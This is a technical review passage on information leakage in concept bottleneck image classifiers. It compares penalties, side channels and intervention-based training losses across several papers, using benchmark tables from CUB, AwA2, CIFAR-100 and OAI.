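Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, apply a bottleneck to the concept layer as a whole. Let Z be the network's internal features and C the concept values that it computes from them. They maximise

I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β I(X;C),

where β now multiplies the compression term. They call the result a minimal sufficient concept layer, but the second term rewards information about the species, and this undermines the claim. The doctored wing value holds 2 bits about the photograph and 2 about the species, while a clean one holds 1 and 1. The last two terms add up to 2 − 2β for the doctored value and 1 − β for the clean one, so the doctored value is better at any β below 1. Galliamov and colleagues tested β from 0.1 to 0.9. Their objective discourages a wing value from recording the background, but not from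 recording the beak.

They turn the objective into a training loss in two ways. The variational variant starts from the fact that C depends on the photograph only through Z, so I(X;C) can't exceed I(Z;C). The objective is therefore at least (1 − β) I(Z;C) + I(C;Y), and maximising this lower bound leads to the loss

task loss + (1 − β)(concept loss − H(C)).

The compression term has disappeared, so a higher β only gives the concept terms less weight. Noise can still limit what the values carry. The network outputs a mean and a noise level for each raw concept score, and the entropy term H(C) rewards more noise. The probabilities 0.97 and 0.91 correspond to raw scores of 3.5 and 2.3, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 would reduce the best guess at the beak to 72% accuracy. But the network can offset this by moving the two means further apart, because it has no fixed targets like those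 of Almudévar and colleagues.

The entropy-based variant treats the entropies of the concepts and the labels as constants and keeps an explicit estimate of the compression term:

task loss + concept loss + β I(X;C).

One variant estimates I(X;C) by comparing how probable a concept value is given its own image with how probable it is across a random batch of images. Galliamov and colleagues found this variant easier to train than the variational one, which reached only 60.8% on CUB until they stopped the gradient of the entropy term from reaching the image encoder. That change raised it to 72.6%.

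They added both penalties to seven existing designs on CUB and AwA2, and to five of them on aPY, a set of photographs in 32 classes. The table gives task accuracy for some of these.

| Dataset and design | No penalty | Variational | Entropy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, soft joint | 70.8 | 72.7 | 72.6 |
| CUB, hard independent | 64.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| CUB, hard autoregressive | 76.1 | 77.7 | 77.4 |
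| AwA2, hard independent | 83.6 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| AwA2, hard autoregressive | 88.4 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| aPY, soft joint | 79.7 | 85.0 | 86.0 |

With a penalty, accuracy rose for every design on CUB and fell slightly for several on AwA2. An ordinary network reached 91.9% on CUB, so most of the gap between it and these designs remained. The main comparison used only 100 epochs of training. After 1,000 epochs, the soft joint model reached 79.5% on CUB without a penalty and 80.6% or 81.0% with one.

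There is reason to doubt that compression produced these gains. Changing β from 0.1 to 0.9 moved accuracy on CUB by less than one point. For the soft joint model, the estimated I(X;C) was higher with the penalties than without them, although it fell for another design. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the unpenalised model had discarded useful features. A simpler possibility is that noise in the concept values improves training regardless of the penalty. Training a model with the noise but with β set to zero would test this.

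Differences of about one percentage point may also mean little, because the hard independent model with the entropy-based penalty has a result of 69.1% in one table and 67.9% in another, both with a reported spread of zero.

The evidence on leakage is more favourable. On CUB, a score for how much concept values reveal about other concepts fell from 4.7 to 2.0 when the penalty was added to the soft joint model. With the most predictive half of the concepts removed, the score fell only from 16.3 to 13.3, so the penalised model with half the concepts leaked far more than the unpenalised model with all of them. The score compares values only with labelled concepts, so it would miss leaked information about an unlabelled feature such as beak shape.

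Galliamov and colleagues report that correcting more groups of concepts steadily improved the penalised models, while the ordinary soft joint model got worse partway through. Averaged over the sequence of corrections on CUB, accuracy was 54.4% without a penalty and about 65% with one. But 65% is below the 73% that the penalised models reach with no corrections. Either corrections lowered their accuracy on average, or the two sets of results come from different setups.

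### Hard values and concepts predicted in sequence

The hard models of Havasi and colleagues are an older, cruder solution. Each concept value is 0 or 1, so it can't carry more than one bit. The label predictor is trained on the true concepts, so the model can't learn to encode extra information in the concept values during training.

Plain hard models are less accurate than soft ones, partly because they predict each concept separately. Suppose a bird is in shadow and its wing is equally likely to be red or brown. Predicting "red wing" and "brown wing" separately gives a 25% chance of both and a 25% chance of neither. The label predictor in a soft model can learn what two scores of 0.5 mean, but in a hard model it receives an impossible combination half the time.

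Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts in sequence. An autoregressive concept predictor estimates each concept from the photograph and from the concepts already chosen:

p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) · p(c₂|x,c₁) · p(c₃|x,c₁,c₂) · …

Once it has chosen "red wing", it can give "brown wing" a probability of zero.

A correction should also affect concepts that come earlier in the sequence. The model samples many lists of concepts, fixes the corrected concept in each, and weights each list by how probable the corrected value was given the earlier choices. Suppose red and brown wings are equally likely given the photograph, and hooked beaks occur in 80% of red-winged birds and 20% of brown-winged ones. If someone corrects the beak to "hooked", lists with red wings get a weight of 0.8 and lists with brown wings 0.2, so the estimated chance of red wings rises from 50% to 80%.

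On CUB, the autoregressive model got all 112 concepts right for 81.4% of birds and the species right for 81.7%. A soft joint model with λ = 0.1 did slightly better on species, at 82.7%, but got all the concepts right for only 47.9% of birds. With λ = 0.01, a soft model got the species right for 82.1% of birds and all the concepts right for only 0.1%.

Part of the difference in concept accuracy probably comes from training time. The plain hard model and the soft independent model train their concept predictors with the same loss. On hospital records, with equal training, both got all the concepts right in 38.7% of cases. On CUB, the hard model scored 68.0% after 150 epochs, and the soft one scored 48.1% after 60. The autoregressive model is slower to train, taking 173 seconds per epoch on the hospital records, compared with 27 for the plain hard model.

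For incomplete concept sets, Havasi and colleagues add the side channel of learned yes/no concepts described earlier. Ordinary gradients can't pass through sampled zeros and ones, so they estimate the side channel's gradient from random samples. When they trained with only some of the concepts, the side channel raised hard models to the accuracy of soft joint ones, and removing its contribution returned them to the accuracy of a hard model without one. This suggests that the side channel held about the same information that the soft models had been leaking. A side channel of yes/no units can still be wide. The one for CUB had 100 units, which can carry up to 100 bits, while identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6.

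Later researchers kept different parts of this design. Debot and Marra kept the rounding. Many others, including Verghese and colleagues, kept the side channel but let it carry continuous numbers. Galliamov and colleagues left out the side channel because they think it harms corrections. They also found that hard models improve slowly when someone corrects only a few concepts.

Almudévar and colleagues make a more basic objection, that rounding removes leaked information from the input to the label predictor but leaves the layer before it just as leaky. On MPI3D, their leak measure for that layer was 28.2% in an autoregressive model and 28.1% in an ordinary one. This criticism is fair for anyone studying the layer itself, but it matters less to someone who only wants the prediction to depend on the named concepts. The autoregressive model's task accuracy on MPI3D was 24.2%, almost the same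 as the strictest minimal model's 24.9%, and it has no γ to tune.

### Narrow values and incomplete concepts

If every concept value holds only its concept, and there is no side channel, the network can't be more accurate than someone who knows only the true concepts. As expected, Espinosa Zarlenga found that on CUB, models that limit leakage lost more accuracy as the number of concepts fell. The drop from 99.9% to 24.9% on MPI3D is an extreme case of the same effect, and a better penalty could not prevent it.

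Higher accuracy from adding concepts doesn't show that the new concepts mean anything. An image encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear classifier can separate the classes using these embeddings, it can very probably still do so using random concept scores computed from them, once the number of scores is proportional to the length of the embedding. Many soft scores can thus together pass on most of the information in the image, even if each one carries little. The paper proposes using a tree of smaller decisions instead, each with its own concepts. If the tree has m decision points, it takes about m times as many random concepts to reproduce the classes.

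The other remedy is a side channel. If a wing value also encodes beak shape, correcting that value erases the beak information, whereas beak shape held in a side channel survives the correction and the network can still identify the bird. Unlike a leaky concept value, a side channel also lets a reader see that something outside the named concepts contributed to the answer.

However, side channels bring back the original problem, and the pressure to use them grows as the concepts cover less of the task. Verghese and colleagues simulated networks with side channels, using five labelled concepts and between 2 and 15 unlabelled ones. The more the task depended on the unlabelled concepts, the more often correcting the labelled ones made predictions worse. They found a similar association on CUB with 80 sets of 50 concepts.

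Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding an extra variable to their model to hold the task information that the concepts lack. Their loss wouldn't stop that variable from also copying the wing colour, so it would need an independence penalty or some other constraint.

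## Keeping some leakage and training the model to obey corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga proposes constraining how the network responds to corrections instead of what its side channel contains. On this view, a network with an incomplete concept set can't be accurate without some leakage, so developers should try to make the leakage harmless. Using a large vision-language model to generate more concepts doesn't remove the need for leakage, because networks built on such concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones.

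### A definition of harmless leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga splits the representation of each concept into the part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and the rest, Rᵢ. In a network with a side channel, C̄ᵢ is the concept value, and the side channel serves as Rᵢ for every concept. Leakage is "benign" if two conditions hold:

- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The side channel holds all the task information that the photograph contains and the concepts lack.
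- Localization: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ), where −i means every concept except i. The concept value still adds as much information about the label, once the side channel and the other concept values are known, as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

In the four-species example, a side channel that holds only the beak shape meets both conditions. A side channel that holds the full species identity is sufficient but not localized. The true wing colour carries 1 bit of information, but the wing value adds none once the side channel holds the species.

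Localization is close to the goal of an independence penalty. If the network predicts wing colour perfectly and each species has one wing colour, exact localization requires that the side channel share no information with wing colour. Localization also rules out the XOR code that penalties on single concepts miss.

However, the localization condition does not prevent leakage when concepts are redundant. If all wings are either red or brown and each colour has its own concept, knowing one concept determines the other. Both sides of the condition are then zero, so the side channel can copy both concepts without violating it.

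The two conditions describe what information the network contains, but not how the label predictor uses it. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore calls benign leakage necessary but not sufficient for a network to be both accurate and correctable.

### Training on corrected concepts

The proposed training method adds one loss, L_int, which is the task loss when the true concepts replace all the predicted ones:

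L_int = E[task loss of f(c, r(x))].

Developers add this term to the usual losses with a weight λ_int. The term requires only one more pass through the label predictor, and it lengthened training by about 10% in one design. As λ_int grows, the label predictor's training approaches the independent training of Koh and colleagues, in which the predictor receives only true concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising L_int leads to sufficiency. For a given side channel, the lowest possible value of L_int with the usual logarithmic loss is

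H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The data fix the first term, so training can reduce the loss only by increasing the second term, which is the information that sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that the label predictor is flexible enough to make the best possible prediction and that corrections leave the side channel unchanged.

L_int also changes how much the label predictor relies on a concept. In the earlier example with an 80% accurate concept and a 90% accurate side channel, only the side channel is right for 18% of birds and only the concept is right for 8%. L_int adds a second set of cases, weighted by λ_int, in which the concept is always right and the side channel is wrong for 10% of birds. When the two disagree, the total weight of cases is now 18 where the side channel is right and 8 + 10λ_int where the concept is right, so the label predictor should follow the concept if λ_int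 is above 1.

Corrections then work, but accuracy without them falls from 90% to 80%. Soft values may avoid this drop. A corrected value is exactly 0 or 1, while most predictions lie in between, so a flexible label predictor could learn to rely more on exact values.

If the concept predictions are already right on the training photographs, replacing them with the true values changes nothing, and L_int has no extra effect. The earlier network with output 0.1c + 0.3z would have zero loss but would still predict "red" after someone changed the concept to "brown".

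### Simplicity bias as a hypothesis

L_int doesn't directly reward localization, since a side channel that holds the whole species also reduces L_int to zero. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localization follows from simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simpler solutions when several fit equally well. Under L_int, the concept value contains the true wing colour. Using that value seems simpler than encoding the wing colour a second time, so training should favour a network that stores only the remaining information elsewhere.

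This step is a hypothesis with indirect support. In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga assigned 22 units of an ordinary network to 22 bird concepts and trained the network with L_int but without a concept loss. The network began to respond to corrections, and those units predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%.

A simpler explanation for that result is that L_int trains the label predictor to treat a certain unit as wing colour, and the ordinary task loss then favours encoding wing colour there. The experiment also doesn't show that wing colour is absent from the other units.

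Some earlier results are evidence against the hypothesis. In the wing-colour example, gradient descent divided the weight between two copies according to their scale, and Hermann and colleagues found that nonlinear networks rely more on amplified features. Most of these bird classifiers also start from a network pre-trained on other photographs. If that network already represents wing colour, keeping a second copy requires little extra learning.

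### The test with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the method on the 22-concept version of CUB. One network had 500 unlabelled units and was trained with λ_int = 5. The baseline was a bottleneck with no side channel, whose label predictor was trained on the true concepts.

The network with the side channel identified 73.31% of the birds, while the bottleneck identified 47.61%. Their concept predictions were about equally good, with AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%. The side-channel network was also more accurate on average over a series of concept corrections.

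Both label predictors were linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare the five largest weights for each species. The leaky network and the bottleneck shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45, while a 500-unit network trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky network uses the concepts much as the bottleneck does, and asks why only the bottleneck should count as interpretable.

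The evidence that L_int makes corrections work is fairly strong. Marcou and colleagues found the same effect in their own design, where networks with 20 and 500 unlabelled units responded about equally well to corrections once trained with L_int. Correcting all 22 concepts on CUB raised accuracy from 68% to above 90%. Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the main result on four other datasets. One of these has 717 kinds of scene and only about 20 photographs of each, so some networks trained on it also had 75% dropout on the side channel to stop it from memorising the training set.

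The evidence on interpretability is weaker, because none of these measures shows how much of a prediction comes from the 500 units. Concept AUC evaluates the concept predictor but not how the label predictor uses its output. The weight comparison covers only the top five. If each of the 500 units had a tenth of the weight of a top concept, and the units and concepts all varied independently with equal variance, the units together would contribute as much variance as the five concepts (500 × 0.1² = 5 × 1²).

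The overlap of 2.01 is also less damning when compared with chance, since five weights chosen at random from 522 would have an average overlap of only 0.05 with the bottleneck's top five. A network that hardly responds to corrections can therefore still have an overlap about forty times the chance level, so overlap is a poor test of whether the concepts matter.

A random-concept test would answer this more directly. If the network kept most of its accuracy with another bird's concepts, the 500 units would be determining most predictions. A random-side-channel test would show how well the concepts work without the right side channel. Debot and Marra's reliance score would also help. The 26-point gap in accuracy already suggests that the units determine the answer for at least about a quarter of the birds, since the concept predictions were no better than the bottleneck's.

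Missing concepts also probably don't explain most of this gap. Marcou and colleagues gave a linear classifier the true values of 22 CUB concepts chosen by a similar procedure, and it identified 84.9% of the birds. The missing concepts therefore account for about 15 percentage points of error, while the bottleneck got 52% of the birds wrong. Most of its mistakes probably came from wrong concept predictions.

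The 500 units could have raised accuracy to 73% just by carrying a better copy of the labelled concepts, which is leakage around the channel. They probably also carry information the concepts lack, because the side-channel network did better after several corrections than the bottleneck did with every concept corrected. The argument for keeping some leakage is stronger on AwA2 with nine concepts, where networks with side channels are much more accurate than even the true concepts allow.

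Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a non-leaky network can't fully explain a task with an incomplete concept set either. But if a non-leaky bottleneck encodes only wing colour, wing colour fully accounts for the network's output, even though the network can't distinguish two species that share it. A leaky network may get the species right, but a reader can't tell which part of the answer came from wing colour.

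### Correcting only some of the concepts

Someone using a network with 50 concepts will usually correct only a few, but L_int trains the network only for the case where all 50 are right. Verghese and colleagues also show that a correction can fail even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly holds.

In their construction, the side channel r records whether the *predicted* wing colour ĉ matches the true beak shape u, with red wings and hooked beaks coded as 1 and brown wings and straight beaks as 0. Thus r = ĉ XOR u, and the label predictor can recover the beak shape by computing ĉ XOR r. Suppose a bird has red wings and a hooked beak, but the network predicts brown wings. Then ĉ = 0 and r = 1, so the label predictor decodes the beak correctly and outputs "brown, hooked". If a birdwatcher corrects the wings to red, ĉ becomes 1 but r stays at 1, so the decoded beak becomes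 straight and the output changes to "red, straight".

The correction has replaced one mistake with another. If concept predictions are wrong 1% of the time, the side channel is only 0.08 bits short of being sufficient.

The possible harm that Verghese and colleagues describe as arbitrarily large depends on the scale of the label. They use a numerical label, c + bu, so a mistake about the beak adds b² times as much error as one about the wings. Increasing b also spreads the labels further apart, and the added error is always less than 4p times the label's variance, where p is the share of concept predictions that are wrong. If the task is to name the species, accuracy doesn't change.

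On CUB, networks were trained on sets of 50 concepts, and the concepts were then corrected in 512 random orders. Without L_int, correcting all 50 raised the average loss by 0.0198 nats. With L_int, it lowered the loss by 0.0019 nats. Even with L_int, the loss rose above its value before any correction at some point in 91.2% of the orders.

These increases were common but small. Any rise above 0.00000001 nats counted, and the largest rise for each network averaged 0.0054, equivalent to reducing the probability of the right species by about half a percent. The harm to some individual birds may be larger than these averages. The corrections came from CUB's original marks for each photograph, which are noisy, so some corrections probably introduced errors in the concepts.

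To reduce the harm, Verghese and colleagues add a second loss. During training, they choose a random set S of concepts that are already correct, correct one more concept i, and penalise any rise in the task loss:

L_mono = E[max(0, loss after correcting S and i − loss after correcting S)].

This loss can change the side channel and the label predictor, but not the concept predictions. Adding it to L_int reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average largest rise to 0.0004 nats. Accuracy without corrections was 78.1%, compared with 77.9% with neither loss.

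### Concept embedding models and random corrections

An older design already trained on partly corrected concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", both computed from the photograph. The network also estimates the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present, and passes on a mixture:

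ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻.

If the network gives "red wing" a probability of 0.1, the label predictor receives a mix of 10% of the "present" vector and 90% of the "absent" one. A birdwatcher who corrects the concept sets this probability, p̂ᵢ, to 1, so the label predictor receives only the "present" vector. That vector also depends on the photograph, so it can still carry information about the beak shape, which the correction would have erased in an ordinary soft bottleneck.

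During training, a procedure called RandInt replaces each p̂ᵢ with its true value with probability 0.25. On CUB, this slightly reduced accuracy without corrections but made corrections much more effective. Espinosa Zarlenga treats RandInt as an approximate form of L_int, but the two train the model on quite different cases. With 22 concepts, RandInt corrects an average of 5.5 per example and would correct all 22 in about one of every 18 trillion examples.

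This may explain why RandInt and L_int affect side channels differently. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that corrections did little in networks with many unlabelled units, and that RandInt did not help these networks. L_int later did help them. *Concept embedding models* handled corrections better than these networks, even though their vectors had the same total number of values.

*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) points to two other limits of RandInt. RandInt treats all concepts as equally likely to need correction, and it penalises a wrong answer by the same amount however many corrections came before. The paper's alternative learns which concepts to ask about and penalises mistakes more heavily when more corrections have been made.

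It is less clear whether the vectors make the network more interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained networks on a quarter of CUB's concepts and tried to predict the rest from the concept layer. Accuracy was 94.3% with the two-vector design and 91.8% with the side-channel design, and they took the higher accuracy as a sign of more interpretable representations. Almudévar and colleagues, however, count similar information about withheld properties as a leak.

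A few wrong corrections did less damage to the two-vector networks than to ordinary bottlenecks, which is another hint of extra information. The researchers suggest that even the wrong vector carries information about the species. This information protects against human mistakes, but it also means that the concept's stated value accounts for only part of its effect.

### Leakage poisoning

Extra information helps only while it is reliable. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added specks of black and white noise to test photographs and then corrected the concepts. With every concept corrected, ordinary bottlenecks were as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, but concept embedding models did much worse on the noisy ones.

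The difference arises because a side channel or a photograph-dependent vector still reaches the label predictor after a correction, and noise can push it to values that never occurred in training. In an ordinary bottleneck, corrections replace the network's estimates with constants, so nothing from the noisy photograph reaches the predictor once all the concepts have been corrected.

Suppose a corrected "red wing" adds 3 to the log-odds of a red-winged species, and the side channel normally adds between −1 and 1. If noise makes the side channel add −5, the total is −2 and the network still predicts a brown-winged species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. L_int doesn't guarantee protection against it, because training pairs the true concepts only with side channels from ordinary photographs. An independent side channel can fail this way too, since noise can corrupt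 it even if it holds only the beak shape.

They propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability, which requires that after someone corrects a set of concepts, the network be at least as accurate as the best predictor that sees only those concepts. In the four-species example, a network given the correct wing colour should be right at least half the time, however bad the photograph is, because it could do that well using the wing colour alone.

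This is the most serious gap in the case for benign leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on poisoning, acknowledges the concerns about distribution shift but sets them aside, arguing that shortcut learning affects all neural networks. Shortcut learning is a general problem, but the failure after a full set of corrections is specific to designs with leakage, since the ordinary bottlenecks recovered.

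### MixCEM

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed MixCEM to use extra information on familiar photographs and reduce it on unfamiliar ones. It again has a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept, but builds each from two parts:

cᵢ = c̄ᵢ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) rᵢ(x).

The global part, c̄ᵢ, is the same for every photograph. The residual part, rᵢ(x), carries the extra information, and the entropy H(p̂ᵢ) controls how much of it gets through. The network keeps 92% of the residual at a concept probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. This relies on the finding that concept predictions were less certain on noisy photographs. After training, the researchers adjust the probabilities on separate data so that they better reflect the network's true uncertainty.

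Besides the task and concept losses, the training loss has a third term, which is the task loss when the network uses the true concepts and only the global vectors. This term resembles L_int with the side channel removed, and it makes the global vectors useful on their own. Training also uses RandInt and randomly drops residuals. At test time, the network averages its predictions over 50 random selections of residuals.

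On clean photographs, the design costs little accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without corrections.

| Design | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.4 | 89.3 |
| Soft joint bottleneck | 56.5 | 76.3 |
| Bottleneck with side channel | 72.1 | 89.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 74.4 | 90.1 |
| MixCEM | 74.5 | 88.7 |

With noise in up to 10% of the image, corrected MixCEMs were up to about 48 percentage points more accurate than corrected concept embedding models on AwA2 with nine concepts. Corrected MixCEMs usually met the minimum standard, but not on CIFAR-10 and not always on CelebA, where the concept labels are noisy. MixCEMs remained fragile without corrections. On CUB with 22 concepts, 5% noise reduced MixCEM's accuracy to 29.7% and the concept embedding model's to 24.1%.

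The entropy gate can help only if the network is unsure of its concepts when its extra information is unreliable. The researchers also used a version of CUB with misleading backgrounds. Yellow-headed blackbirds, for example, appear on aircraft carriers in training and in saunas in the test. A network may still recognise the yellow head with complete confidence, so the gate would let through the misleading background as well.

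Once every concept was correct, MixCEM still beat the intervention-trained design from *Learning to Receive Help* by more than 10 points on the incomplete version. The global vectors and the random dropping of residuals may explain more of this lead than the gate does. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues themselves suggest that constant vectors help against misleading backgrounds because they block information unrelated to the concepts.

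MixCEM also needs a person who can judge the concepts. If noise hides the wing from the birdwatcher too, nobody can correct the wing concept, and some of the poisoned information may still get through. Even when people can correct every concept, the network isn't always as accurate as it is on clean photographs, because the noise may also hide properties that no concept covers.

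## Whether the penalties make models use their concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga expects training on corrected concepts to be enough to make a network with a side channel use its concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues disagree, expecting the side channel to copy concept information anyway unless a penalty prevents it.

The 2023 benchmark by Zabounidis and colleagues is relevant to both views, although it predates Espinosa Zarlenga's paper by three years. They trained the label predictor on the true concepts, so their task loss was the same as L_int. Their unpenalised networks show the effect of L_int without a task loss on predicted concepts, and their penalised networks show what a penalty adds.

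### The networks and the three tests

Zabounidis and colleagues compared an unrestricted side channel with three restricted ones, which used a decorrelation penalty, whitening and the CLUB mutual-information penalty. Each network began with layers pre-trained on ordinary photographs, then split into a concept layer and a side channel of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 units. The label predictor had one layer for CIFAR-100 and CUB and three for OAI. The baseline was a bottleneck with no side channel. They averaged their results over three training runs.

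They used four datasets. OAI and CUB with voted labels have complete concept sets, while CIFAR-100 and CUB with the original marks have incomplete ones.

After training, the researchers replaced parts of each network's internal values and measured accuracy again. They substituted the correct concepts, then the concepts predicted for a different input chosen at random, and finally an arbitrary side channel. A network that relies on its concepts should respond as follows.

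| Test | Complete concept set | Incomplete but useful concept set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct concepts | As accurate as a plain bottleneck given the same concepts | More accurate than that bottleneck |
| Random concepts | Close to guessing | A clear drop, possibly close to guessing |
| Random side channel | Little or no change | A clear drop |

If the concepts are useless for the task, the network should ignore them. Randomizing the concepts should then have no effect on accuracy, and randomizing the side channel should reduce accuracy to chance.

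### Results with random concepts and random side channels

The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the widest side channels in the comparison.

| Dataset | Method | Unchanged | Correct concepts | Random concepts | Random side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Plain bottleneck | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| | No penalty | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| | Decorrelation | 60 | 73 | 59 | 2 |
| | Whitening | 60 | 68 | 59 | 2 |
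| | Mutual information | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |
| CUB, voted labels | Plain bottleneck | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| | No penalty | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| | Decorrelation | 79 | 94 | 61 | 16 |
| | Whitening | 79 | 96 | 60 | 22 |
| | Mutual information | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |
| OAI | Plain bottleneck | 69 | 96 | 39 | – |
| | No penalty | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
| | Decorrelation | 72 | 82 | 56 | 57 |
| | Whitening | 71 | 90 | 38 | 56 |
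| | Mutual information | 67 | 94 | 40 | 66 |
| CUB, original marks | Plain bottleneck | 47 | 37 | 2 | – |
| | No penalty | 76 | 77 | 74 | 2 |
| | Decorrelation | 76 | 77 | 72 | 2 |
| | Whitening | 77 | 79 | 74 | 2 |
| | Mutual information | 73 | 75 | 54 | 5 |

On CIFAR-100, giving the unpenalised network random superclasses lowered its accuracy by one percentage point. Decorrelation and whitening didn't change this, but with the mutual-information penalty, random superclasses lowered accuracy from 60% to 8%. That is close to the lowest accuracy one could expect. A random superclass is right for one picture in 20, and this network identified 83% of pictures when given the right superclass, so it would score about 4% even if it always chose a class from the superclass it received.

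The results with the random side channel support the same conclusion. The network with the mutual-information penalty scored 11%, the same as the plain bottleneck with no side channel, so it was getting about as much information from the superclass as a network that has only the superclass to use. The other three networks scored 2%, compared with 1% for guessing.

On CUB with voted labels, a network needs no side channel. Yet a network trained without a penalty still identified 75% of birds when it received another bird's concepts. Decorrelation and whitening reduced this to about 60%, and the mutual-information penalty reduced it to 19%. The network trained with the mutual-information penalty still depended on its side channel more than it should have, since substituting a random one cut its accuracy from 76% to 44%. Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty did not remove all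 of the overlap.

On OAI, testing with random concepts is not enough to tell whitening and the mutual-information penalty apart. Both methods scored 39%, which is the floor because the plain bottleneck also scores 39% with random concepts, probably because some arthritis grades are much more common than others. Randomizing the side channel lowered the whitened network's score from 71% to 56%, but lowered the score with the mutual-information penalty only from 67% to 66%. The whitened network needed both the concepts and the side channel, which may be why correct concepts helped it slightly less.

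Decorrelation did poorly on CIFAR-100, but a heavier or corrected penalty might have done better. The penalty's printed formula skips some concept–unit pairs, as explained earlier, and the table has only one result per method. Still, the gap between 59% and 8% is so large that variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it.

Accuracy also can't show whether a network in these tests follows a wrong concept or is merely confused by the contradiction. Suppose the network receives a picture of a shark with the superclass "flowers". If it follows the concept, it should answer with one of the five flowers, whereas a confused network might answer "tractor". Both answers count as errors, but only the first shows that the network uses the concept as its name suggests. Counting how often the answer falls inside the supplied superclass would separate the two cases. On CIFAR-100, the 11% accuracy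 with a random side channel suggests that the network mostly follows the superclass, because a confused network would have scored less.

The contradiction is also further from the training data for some networks than for others. If the side channel is independent of the superclass, training includes every pairing of the two. An unpenalised network has never received "flowers" together with a side channel that indicates a shark, so its response to that pairing is partly an accident of training.

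### Correct concepts can hide the problem

With random concepts, the unpenalised networks lost only one point of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and four on CUB with voted labels. Yet they do well on the usual test of concept models, in which researchers correct the concepts and check whether accuracy rises. Correct concepts raised their accuracy from 60% to 72% and from 79% to 93%, respectively.

A small concept weight is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the side channel gives every class a score, and the concept channel adds 1 point to each class in the named superclass. For a murky photograph of a shark, the side channel gives "shark" 3.0, "dolphin" 3.2 and everything else close to 0. The concept predictor has wrongly predicted "aquatic mammals", so "dolphin" scores highest, at 4.2. Once someone corrects the superclass to "fish", "shark" scores highest, at 4.0.

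For a clear photograph, the side channel might give "shark" a score of 5.0 and no other class more than 3.0. If a random superclass such as "flowers" adds one point to each flower class, "shark" still has the highest score. The correct concept determines the answer when the top scores are close, but a random one usually supports a class whose score is too low for the extra point to matter. A network can therefore improve a good deal with correct concepts even though the side channel determines nearly all of its answers.

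On CUB, the network with whitening and the one with the mutual-information penalty both reached 96% accuracy when given correct concepts. With random concepts, the whitened network still scored 60%, while the other scored 19%. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that a gain from correct concepts is not enough to show that leakage is low. They propose that with a complete concept set, accuracy under random concepts should be near guessing.

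The voted labels make correct-concept scores on CUB look even better, because the correct list of concepts is almost enough to identify the species. A birdwatcher who can see only part of the bird could not supply that list.

These results count against Espinosa Zarlenga's suggestion that L_int leads the network to keep concept information in the concept channel. The unpenalised networks were trained on exactly that loss with error-free concepts, and their side channels still held enough information to identify 75% of birds when the concepts were wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga's networks differ in some ways, including their width and an extra loss on predicted concepts. But that extra loss rewards good answers when the concepts are wrong, which further encourages the network to encode the species in the side channel.

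Marcou and colleagues found that L_int makes wide networks respond to corrections, and the unpenalised networks in the benchmark responded too. But Marcou and colleagues measured accuracy only with correct concepts, so their results don't show how much of the answer the side channel determines. One of their figures suggests that the side channel retains some influence. On AwA2 with all 85 concepts, a linear classifier given the true concepts identifies every animal, while their network still made errors after every concept had the correct value.

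### Width and measured dependence

On CUB with voted labels and on OAI, Zabounidis and colleagues found that accuracy with correct concepts fell steadily as they widened the side channel when it was unpenalised or decorrelated. Accuracy held up when they used whitening or the mutual-information penalty.

On CIFAR-100, where the side channel must supply information missing from the concepts, the unpenalised and decorrelated networks' accuracy with correct concepts peaked at a side channel of about two units and then fell as the channel widened. With the mutual-information penalty, accuracy kept rising. A developer without an effective penalty is therefore safer using a very narrow side channel, provided that the missing information fits in it.

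A developer would also like to know, without running the tests, whether a network will respond to corrections. Zabounidis and colleagues measured the cross-correlation between concepts and side channel in each trained network, and estimated the mutual information between them by fitting CLUB's small network for five epochs. They checked how well each measure predicted accuracy with correct concepts. The table gives r², the share of the variation in that accuracy that a straight-line fit explains.

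| Side-channel units | CIFAR-100: correlation / mutual information | CUB: correlation / mutual information | OAI: correlation / mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.28 / 0.22 | 0.53 / 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.49 / 0.02 | 0.36 / 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.11 / 0.56 | 0.70 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.44 |
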